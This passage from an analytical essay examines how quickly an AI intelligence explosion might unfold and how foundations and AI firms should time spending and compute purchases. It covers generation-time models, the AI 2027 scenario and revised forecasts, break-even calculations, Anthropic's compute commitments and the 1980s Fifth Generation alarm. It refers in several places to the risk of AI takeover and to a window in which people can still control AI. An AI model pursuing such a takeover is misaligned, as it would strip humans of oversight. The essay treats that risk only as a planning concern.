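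Growth could reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times shrank towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, never add up to more than 24 months, so infinitely many would fit into two years. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any date. No amount of improvement per round can make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. In the standard models, growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, apart from a narrow set of exceptions. When a model includes the time each round takes, it becomes normal for such growth not to reach infinity in finite time.

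The length of the shortest possible round can greatly affect how much time a foundation has to respond. The foundation has little reason to care whether software becomes infinitely efficient or only a thousand times better, which takes about ten doublings. In the earlier example, *r* = 2 and the first doubling takes six months. If each round brings one doubling and takes at least three months, the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. Ten doublings then take 34 months instead of 20, and someone convinced after the third has 21 months left instead of less than seven. If rounds can shrink to one month, ten doublings take only 22 months and most of the extra time disappears. Getting several doublings out of each round would also reduce the extra time.

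The time available depends heavily on how far firms can shorten model training. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make their own training faster, but did not suggest that this could go on forever. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives generation times that vary widely with the kind of improvement. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades, a better pretraining method takes months, and a better scaffold (the program that directs a model's work) can take seconds. The quickest improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out soon if the model itself stayed the same.

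According to the paper, an explosion would pass through several phases if rounds have a minimum length. Progress is steady at first, at the pace of human research. It accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, becomes steady again at a much higher pace once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. A foundation that missed the start of the acceleration might therefore still have some time at the higher speed, but it would have to keep up with very fast progress. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

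This also limits what anyone can learn from measurements. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months are consistent both with growth to infinity and with growth that always stays finite. Without strong assumptions about what comes later, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion. The paper therefore suggests requiring leading firms to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Auditors could check these using training start and end dates, without having to settle how capable a model was. A legal minimum wait like the one Amodei proposes would go further by stopping the rounds from getting shorter.

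### From days to a decade

A takeoff lasting days is the hardest case to prepare for, and Cotra thinks people would probably not notice it in time. It would require AI to become far more capable through improvements that take minutes or hours, without anyone training a large new model. The time needed to train each new generation of models makes this less likely, but someone might discover a much faster way to train.

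The best-known detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a slower takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. A fictional American firm has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by September. The firm keeps its best systems for its own research and releases only a smaller version of the March system to the public, in July. In the autumn, the people in charge must choose between racing ahead and slowing down, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

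The firm has about seven months between its superhuman coder and the choice in the autumn. A foundation that watches only the models on sale has about three, because the firm has its models before it releases them. An evaluator inside the firm could give the foundation most of the other four months' warning, if the firm allowed the evaluator to report what it had seen.

Even the people behind the AI 2027 scenario thought events would probably move more slowly than it describes. *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out, and that others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five outcomes would be slower. A foundation could reasonably test its plans against the scenario, but planning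 only for that case would be a poor choice.

Cotra's default is about twelve months between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. *AI 2027* has a takeoff of similar length, though it starts from a slightly different point. A year of takeoff can easily leave only six months to respond, as in the example at the beginning.

The transition could also take a decade if *r* is below 1, if the explosion has to wait for new chip factories, or if people remain a bottleneck, as Narayanan expects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows that even a transition this slow could be very disruptive, since institutions might have to deal with a century of change in ten years. But a foundation would have time to correct its mistakes, and people it hired after the first signs could still become experts before the transition ended.

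### Forecasts that have moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since publishing *AI 2027*. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, about 50% longer than in the scenario. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%.

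The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading firm would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates forward only slightly but changed their method. They had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, although nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, and also tried using AI firms' revenue.

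The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless firms deliberately slowed down a lot. They define this roughly as AI that a firm would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If both forecasts are right, the second kind of AI could easily arrive less than a year after the first.

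They had calculated from METR's figures that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their own model had been badly wrong about this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given such a speed-up by November a chance of less than 4%. They then tried several methods of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher:

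| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability gain on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

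The dates are close together, but this is weaker support than it seems because the methods share much of their evidence. If METR overestimated AI's part in the acceleration, or if Anthropic staff overestimated their own speed-up, several of the dates would move later. Most of the simpler methods also leave out any further speed-up from automation, though, and including it could make their dates earlier. The full model does include it, but its date also moves later if the model has to match a much smaller speed-up in May.

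Karthik Tadepalli wrote an earlier explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he rejects the conclusion that superintelligence is likely that year. He points out that METR studied how far AI is automating AI research. The next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything, may need data from fields outside AI research, or progress on work that is hard to score. METR's report contains no evidence on this step, so someone who already expected it to take a long time has no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration.

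If Tadepalli's objection is right, a firm could automate its research in 2027 and then take years to build AI that is superhuman at everything else, two events that many forecasts treat as one. A foundation would then have its clearest sign early and a long time to respond. But the AI labour available in those years might be good mainly at AI research, which would limit what a reserve could buy.

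Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz concludes that, whoever is right, a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

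Within ten months, one group of forecasters went from expecting superintelligence in 2034 to giving roughly even odds that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. A foundation that rewrote its whole plan after each update would have slowed its spending in January and rushed it in November. It would do better to decide in advance how much a new forecast should change its spending, and to keep enough money available to change course again.

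### Where different timelines would send the money

A funder also has to decide which of these futures to prepare for, since a dollar can do much more good in one than in another. In January, Forethought compared three cases in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It called the comparison a rough research note, and some of its conclusions rest on the researchers' guesses about how good the future would be in each case.

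If AI research is automated by 2027, money is probably not the main constraint. People who want to make AI safe would be fairly rich, partly through their shares in AI firms, but before automation arrived they would probably fail to spend most of that money usefully. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to start new organisations or train new researchers. The takeoff would probably also be fast, leaving little time to use AI labour while people could still control it.

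The work of experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once is most valuable if automation comes soon, because few others will be ready. Forethought thinks they should probably focus on the 2027 case, while funders can usually do more in the 2035 case. By 2035, funders could have paid for new organisations and large projects, and the takeoff would probably be slower. One reason is that the fastest feedback loop, through software, is likely to be automated first. If firms have not set off an explosion through software by 2035, a later one may have to depend on chips and factories, where feedback is slower.

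The comparison also depends on how valuable a future the money would protect. Forethought estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a handful of people end up with extreme power. The future in the 2035 case would also be 55–90% more valuable than in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments may have more influence by 2045. These figures are far more speculative than the point about spending money well, and a funder can reject them and still accept that point.

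Suppose, for illustration, that a grant programme would reduce the chance of an AI takeover by 0.1 percentage points in the 2027 case and 0.2 points in the 2035 case, because more time makes the money more useful. If the future in the 2035 case is also 1.4 times as valuable, the programme would do 2.8 times as much good in that case. The funder should design it for 2035 unless 2027 is more than 2.8 times as likely. A funder should therefore aim for 2035 if it gives 2027 a 40% chance and 2035 a 30% chance, but for 2027 if it gives them 70% and 15%. The November forecasts could change a funder's priorities even if the funder accepts everything in Forethought's comparison.

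If a foundation could not spend its last billion dollars well before the end of 2027, it has a reason to save that billion, since doing so would lose little in the 2027 case and could do a lot of good in the 2035 case. But a foundation can raise the limit on how much it is able to spend. Coefficient Giving has already done so by approving grants faster and making larger ones, and each new grantmaker raises it further. A foundation should find out how much it could spend well if it tried before it concludes that the rest has to wait.

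Some choices depend strongly on when automation arrives. Forethought expects shares in today's leading AI firms to be most useful if it comes soon, since over ten or twenty years a crash or a new competitor is more likely. Detailed plans that use today's safety methods are also most useful if automation comes soon. Outreach to school and university students, and support for politicians at the start of their careers, would help only if it takes longer.

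### What a reserve could still do

The earlier plan for spending $10 billion in stages, with $150 million in the first month and twice as much each month after that, makes it possible to compare the scenarios. The response times below assume that the foundation can start on the day it sees a convincing sign:

| Scenario | Response time | Spent in time | What this means for a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
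| Takeoff of days | None | $0 | Only earlier spending helps |
| *AI 2027*, watching public models | About 3 months | $1.05bn | Keep it small, or sign contracts in advance that allow much faster spending |
| Cotra's twelve months | About 6 months | $9.45bn | A large reserve can work if the foundation is ready |
| Transition of a decade | Years | All of it | Spend gradually and learn from the results |

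A foundation can estimate the value of being ready without knowing which row is right. Suppose it gives the takeoff of days a 10% chance and each of the others 30%. If it can act at once, it expects to spend about 61% of the reserve in time. If it needs three months to approve anything, it spends nothing in the *AI 2027* case and only $1.05 billion in Cotra's, and the expected share falls to about 33%. Agreeing on approvals and contracts beforehand would therefore nearly double the share it expects to spend in time, and would cost very little if no explosion came.

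A firm can move its own hardware and AI labour to safety work within days, and it sees the signs months before anyone outside. In a takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027*, only the firm could use most of the time available for a response, and a foundation would have to do most of its work before the first clear sign appeared.

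## What a false alarm costs, and what a late start costs

A foundation that does most of its work before the first clear sign will sometimes be preparing for an explosion that never comes. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the consequences of a false alarm and of a late start, which differ for a foundation and a firm.

A foundation that responds to a false alarm loses most of the money it spent, but rarely all of it. Forethought points out that research aimed at an early explosion also builds a group of researchers who can move to other problems if AI takes longer. The foundation also loses the growth that money would have earned. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If a foundation's money grew that fast, $1 kept for ten years would become between $2.60 and $9.30.

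Losing credibility over a false alarm makes it harder to persuade others when the next alarm comes. Suppose a foundation with $1 billion can usually persuade other donors to add $2 billion. If a false alarm halves the amount it can raise from them, it will have $2 billion to direct next time instead of $3 billion, the same reduction as if it had lost its own $1 billion. It can limit the damage by publishing its probabilities beforehand, because giving an explosion a 20% chance makes clear that it probably won't happen.

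A foundation that starts late keeps its money but cannot use much of it. It also loses opportunities that money cannot restore, such as a deal between rival firms before they know which of them will win.

A firm that slowed down because of a false alarm may have lost its lead. One that ordered computing capacity for a huge rise in demand has to pay for data centres its customers do not need.

Results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that, in ordinary times, a leading firm can fall behind for a few months, keep growing and catch up later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in those three months, after a period in which its models had compared poorly with its rivals'. OpenAI had just come out of a slower period itself. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the same quarter as demand for its newer models picked up, according to The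 Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

A false alarm, by definition, happens in ordinary times, so a firm that slows down for an intelligence explosion that isn't coming will probably get its place back. It is likely to lose its lead for good only if the explosion is real and its rivals don't slow down. That risk is a serious objection to one firm slowing down by itself, but firms should not count it as part of the harm from a false alarm.

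### A funder's break-even point

Suppose that each unit of money a foundation spends now is worth 1 if an explosion comes and 0.2 if it does not. Money it holds back is worth 1 if no explosion comes. If one does come, that money is worth only 0.5, because the foundation can't place half of it in time. These numbers are invented. With *p* as the probability of an explosion, the expected values are

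spend now: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

hold: *p* × 0.5 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − 0.5*p*

Spending now is better when 1.3*p* is more than 0.8, so when *p* is above 62%. If the foundation could place only a tenth of its money in time, holding would be worth 1 − 0.9*p*, and spending now would be better when *p* is above 47%.

Both figures are far higher than the 10% break-even point in the earlier examples, where a late start was nine times as bad as a false alarm. Here a false alarm wastes 0.8 and a late start only 0.5. The example assumes that a unit of useful work is equally valuable whether or not an explosion comes, which is probably wrong if an explosion could kill everyone. If the same work is worth three times as much when an explosion comes, the break-even point falls from 62% to 35%. If it is worth ten times as much, the point falls to 14%.

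AI labour could have the opposite effect. If each unit placed at crunch time did twice as much good as a unit spent today, the half that the foundation placed in time would do as much good as spending everything now. Holding would then be as good as spending now if an explosion came and better if none did, so no probability would justify spending now. People who agree about *p* can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about how much good a dollar will do in the final months.

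The 0.5 is also an average, which can mislead a foundation about how to divide its money. The amount a foundation can place in time is more likely to be a fixed sum than a fixed fraction of what it holds. Say it has 100 units and could place 50 in a hurry. The first 50 units it holds are worth 1 each whatever happens, so it should always keep them. Any further units it held would be worth nothing in an explosion, so it should spend them now if *p* is above 44%. At *p* = 50%, the expected value is 60 if it spends everything, 75 if it holds everything, and 80 if it spends half and holds half. A foundation should therefore estimate how much it could place at short notice, keep about that much, and apply the break-even rule only to the rest.

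### What waiting is worth

*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out an economic theory of choices like this one. In its best-known example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600, which it can never get back. The factory makes one widget a year, which sells for $200 today. Next year the price will go to either $300 or $100, with equal odds, and stay there forever. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $773. Waiting gives up a year of sales, but the firm avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

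The extra $173 is the value of waiting. It exists because the firm cannot undo the investment and learns something useful during the year. It also depends on the firm being able to build the same factory a year later. But a foundation that waits for clear signs of an explosion may no longer be able to do most of what it had planned.

In the funder's example, holding saves 0.8 per unit if no explosion comes, and loses whatever the foundation cannot place in time if one does. The table shows how the value of waiting shrinks as the signs come later and the foundation can place less:

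| Share of held money placed in time | Gain from holding, per unit, at *p* = 50% | Spending now is better above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | No probability |
| 90% | 0.35 | 89% |
| 50% | 0.15 | 62% |
| 10% | −0.05 | 47% |
| None | −0.10 | 44% |

Evidence of Anthropic's acceleration took 13 months to reach the public. If other signs are as slow, a foundation could easily be in one of the bottom two rows of the table.

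The table assumes that the signs are always right. If they miss a fifth of explosions and give a false alarm in a fifth of the other cases, money held back is worth 0.4 if an explosion comes and 0.84 if it doesn't. The break-even point then falls from 62% to 52%, so unreliable signs weaken the case for waiting, as late signs do.

Pindyck later applied the theory to environmental policy and pointed out that irreversibility can be a reason to wait or a reason to act early. A country cannot recover the money it spends on pollution controls, but it may also be unable to reverse the damage from pollution. Preparing for an intelligence explosion involves the same trade-off, and the theory can't settle when to act without an estimate of how much each irreversible loss matters.

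A foundation can also use the theory to estimate what earlier warning is worth. At *p* = 50%, raising the share of its funds it could place from 50% to 90% adds 0.2 to the value of every unit it holds. For a $1 billion fund, that is like having another $200 million. Independent evaluators inside AI firms, or faster approvals at the foundation, could be very good value even at tens of millions of dollars a year.

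### Why a firm cannot buy for the fastest scenario

An AI firm can't wait for the signs before ordering more computing, because a data centre takes a year or two to build. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the problem a "cone of uncertainty". The company's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, to between $8 billion and $10 billion. He did not know whether it would be $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, but he already had to decide how much computing to have in 2027.

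*Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* (Sources) reports Amodei as saying that a firm that buys too little computing power loses customers to competitors, while one that buys too much risks bankruptcy. How large an error it can survive depends on its profit margins. Amodei wanted Anthropic to be safe even if revenue came in at the 10th percentile of its forecasts, and he accused some unnamed rivals of "YOLOing". In an interview from the same month, which Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because a data centre is a cost.

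Amodei thought there was about an even chance that within one to three years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning vast numbers of AI systems that could match Nobel Prize winners. In February 2026 Patel asked him why anyone who believed that would hold back from buying as much computing power as possible.

Amodei answered that if Anthropic's revenue started 2026 at $10 billion a year and kept growing tenfold annually, it would reach $100 billion by the start of 2027 and $1 trillion a year later. To be ready for that, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in all. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the firm from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

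He was fairly confident about the technology and much less so about how quickly it would bring in money. Even if AI found a cure for every disease, firms would still have to make the drugs and get them approved. Revenue might reach trillions of dollars within a year or two of the country of geniuses arriving, or it could possibly take as long as five.

Patel objected that a firm with such an AI would not need to wait for customers, because it could use the geniuses to do AI research. A competitor that bought the full $1 trillion of computing would then pull ahead. Amodei replied that the competitor would gain only some advantage over a firm that bought $300 billion, because returns to extra computing diminish steeply, and that it might go bankrupt first. His answer is persuasive if progress continues roughly as it has, but weaker if AI research becomes self-reinforcing, since a small advantage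 could then grow quickly. A firm that follows Amodei's rule is therefore also betting that the most extreme kind of explosion won't happen.

Even if each firm is careful, the industry as a whole is betting an enormous amount of money. Amodei estimated that it was building 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026, and that the amount was roughly tripling each year and might reach 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion that year.

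### What happens when growth is only fourfold

Suppose a firm has revenue of 10 and orders 60 worth of computing for next year because it expects revenue to grow tenfold. If revenue does reach 100, the firm has 40 left after paying for the computing. Fourfold growth would be exceptional for almost any other company, but it would bring this firm's revenue only to 40. The firm would then be short by 20, which is twice its present revenue.

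Suppose the firm could instead make a cautious order of 24, enough to serve revenue of 40:

| Computing ordered | Left over if revenue could grow fourfold | Left over if revenue could grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | −20 | 40 |
| 24 | 16 | 16, and customers worth 60 go elsewhere |

The large order leaves the firm 36 worse off than the cautious one if growth is fourfold, and 24 better off if growth is tenfold, so it is the better choice only if tenfold growth is more than 60% likely. The firm should want even better odds than that, because it might not survive being 20 short, and then it could not benefit if growth picked up a year later.

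The firm might sell the 36 of computing it doesn't need. It would have to recover 20, or about 56% of what it paid, to avoid a loss. That would be easy if it alone had misjudged demand. But if its rivals had misread the same signs, they would all be trying to sell at the same time as the firm.

The spare machines can be used for research. Amodei told Patel that a firm first decides how much computing to buy, and demand then determines how much of it is left for research. In his simplified example, a firm spends $100 billion on computing, uses half of it to earn $150 billion from customers and the other half for research, and makes a profit of $50 billion. If the firm overestimates demand, it makes less money but has more computing for research, and if it underestimates demand, it makes a larger profit but has too little computing left for research.

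After a false alarm, a firm would have plenty of computing power for safety research, as long as it could pay its bills. If it started late instead, its safety researchers would have to compete for scarce machines with paying customers and with colleagues building the next model, just when safety work mattered most.

### Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments

So far, buying too little has been the greater danger for Anthropic. Its annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about eight times what it was at the start of the year, and well above the $50 billion at the top of Amodei's range. The figure is extrapolated from about a month of sales, and Anthropic says no outsider has verified it. Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months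 of the year.

Anthropic also bought computing at short notice, making a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). This suggests that its earlier orders had been too small.

Late buyers may pay more for computing. Its price has usually fallen by about 30% a year, but in spring 2026 Todd found that it had risen by 30% in four months. An advanced processor rented for around $2 an hour, and Todd guessed that the price might rise towards a typical white-collar wage of about $50 an hour if AI could fully replace a remote worker. A firm or foundation that waited until then could pay 25 times as much.

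Revenue growth has been very hard to extrapolate. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI firms, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Anthropic's own quarterly figures for 2026 vary much more:

| Quarter | Revenue | Compared with the quarter before | Growth if that pace lasted a year |
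|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7bn | | |
| April–June | $11.6bn | 2.5 times | About 38-fold |
| July–September | $17bn | 1.5 times | About 4.5-fold |

A firm that planned from second-quarter growth would have ordered about eight times as much computing as one that planned from third-quarter growth.

OpenAI has come closer to the mistake Amodei warned about. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. In Amodei's example, a firm also goes bankrupt after a 20% shortfall, earning $800 billion instead of $1 trillion. OpenAI can survive a shortfall like this as long as investors keep covering its losses. But *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that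 those losses have grown on the company's own adjusted measure, and cites the Wall Street Journal's view that it is far from profitable.

Anthropic has now made $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and lease agreements, nearly all for computing. Reports in late October gave totals from $542 billion to roughly $800 billion, depending on which contracts they counted. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it uses less computing than it ordered.

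Anthropic's customers are much less committed than the company is. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers were contractually bound to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts.

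Even so, Anthropic could probably survive a false alarm. Mowshowitz puts its money on hand at $131 billion, nearly twice the first year's bill. From late 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow by almost half from October's level and stay there just to cover them, which is demanding but far less so than another tenfold rise. The greater danger is that revenue falls, for example because customers switch to a rival's better model.

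Large commitments also make it harder for a firm to slow down, so buying computing to prepare for an intelligence explosion may leave a firm less able to slow one down. A firm that owes $70.7 billion over the next year whatever happens needs its customers to stay, and a long pause on new models gives them a reason to leave. In the smaller example, a firm that has ordered 60 of computing needs at least sixfold growth to pay for it, so it can hardly afford to delay its next model.

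On the other hand, a firm already has a lot of computing that it could move to safety work. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The second amount is about four-fifths of the total, and Anthropic could redirect much of it without turning away customers.

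### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments spent heavily in response to one famous AI alarm. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. The ten-year project began in 1982. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take over the world's most important industry. Western governments soon started large programmes of their own.

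| Programme | Years | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | About $400 million from the government |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | About $1 billion |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government |
| ESPRIT, first phase, European Community | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half from industry |

The three Western programmes came to roughly $2.7 billion at the exchange rates of the time, nearly seven times what the Japanese government spent. Japan's project produced working machines, but few people wanted them because ordinary computers were improving so quickly. In 1992 the ministry offered its software to anyone for free.

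The alarm about Japan was false, but the money was not all wasted. The American programme, run by the military research agency DARPA, supported work on chips, parallel computers, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles. *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, concludes that the programme had significant technical successes although it never achieved machine intelligence. Nobody has worked out whether the Western programmes kept more or less than the 0.2 per unit in the funder's example. Fear of Japan was also only one motive. DARPA's managers already wanted to bring research on chips and AI together, and European governments were worried about American firms too.

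The loss of credibility came later. In 1987, sales of specialised AI hardware collapsed, and Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and sharply cut its funding for AI. Disappointing products were probably more to blame than the false alarm about Japan. But researchers who had promised a great deal in 1983 found it harder to raise money for years afterwards, and advocates of AI safety could face the same problem after a false alarm.

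Western governments could have gained a lot by waiting, at little risk. Japan's plan would take ten years, its researchers published their work, and a rival that noticed real progress in 1986 would still have had time to respond. A foundation that expects an intelligence explosion to leave it six months or less to respond has far less time, so the 1980s example is better evidence of what a false alarm can cost than of whether to act on an alarm.

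### Which early actions can be undone

A foundation or firm that is unsure about an alarm can start with actions that are easy to reverse. The list below runs roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Action | How to undo it | Loss after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Draft contracts and agree who approves large sums | Leave them unused | Some staff time |
| Move researchers and computing to safety work | Move them back | A few weeks of other research |
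| Buy AI shares | Sell them | Any fall in the price |
| Rent computing with a short notice period | Give notice | A few months' rent |
| Delay training or releasing a model | Resume | Lost time, and perhaps some customers |
| Promise a large grant in instalments | Withhold the later ones | The instalments already paid |
| Start an organisation and train its staff | Wind it down over a year or so | Most of the money, though people keep their skills |
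| Order computing that must be paid for, used or not | Resell it, if anyone wants it | Possibly most of the contract |
| Announce publicly that an explosion has begun | Nobody can | Credibility at the next alarm |

Contract terms can move an action far up or down this list. InterCapital describes a deal from May 2026 in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could end the deal after a false alarm by paying for about three more months, or $3.75 billion. But SpaceX might leave at crunch time, when others would pay far more for the same machines, and that could make a late start worse for Anthropic.

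A firm could avoid that problem by paying for a right that only it can use. Suppose the firm in the earlier example orders 24 of computing and also buys the right to another 36 at today's price. If fourfold and tenfold growth are equally likely, its expected surplus before paying for the right is 28, compared with 16 for the cautious order alone and 10 for the large order. The right is therefore worth up to 12 to the firm. The supplier would be left with unwanted machines half the time, so it could afford to sell the right for 12 only if it could recover at least a third of their cost elsewhere. Such a deal is possible when demand is strong across the industry but will be hard to get when everyone fears a crash.

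A foundation should consider how long an action takes as well as how easily it can be reversed, because some of the hardest actions to undo are also the slowest. Signing a contract can take a week, but training a good researcher takes years. The foundation should therefore start early on training and other slow work that would still be useful after a false alarm. It can wait for stronger evidence before doing anything that is both hard to undo and useless without an intelligence explosion, unless waiting would make that action impossible.
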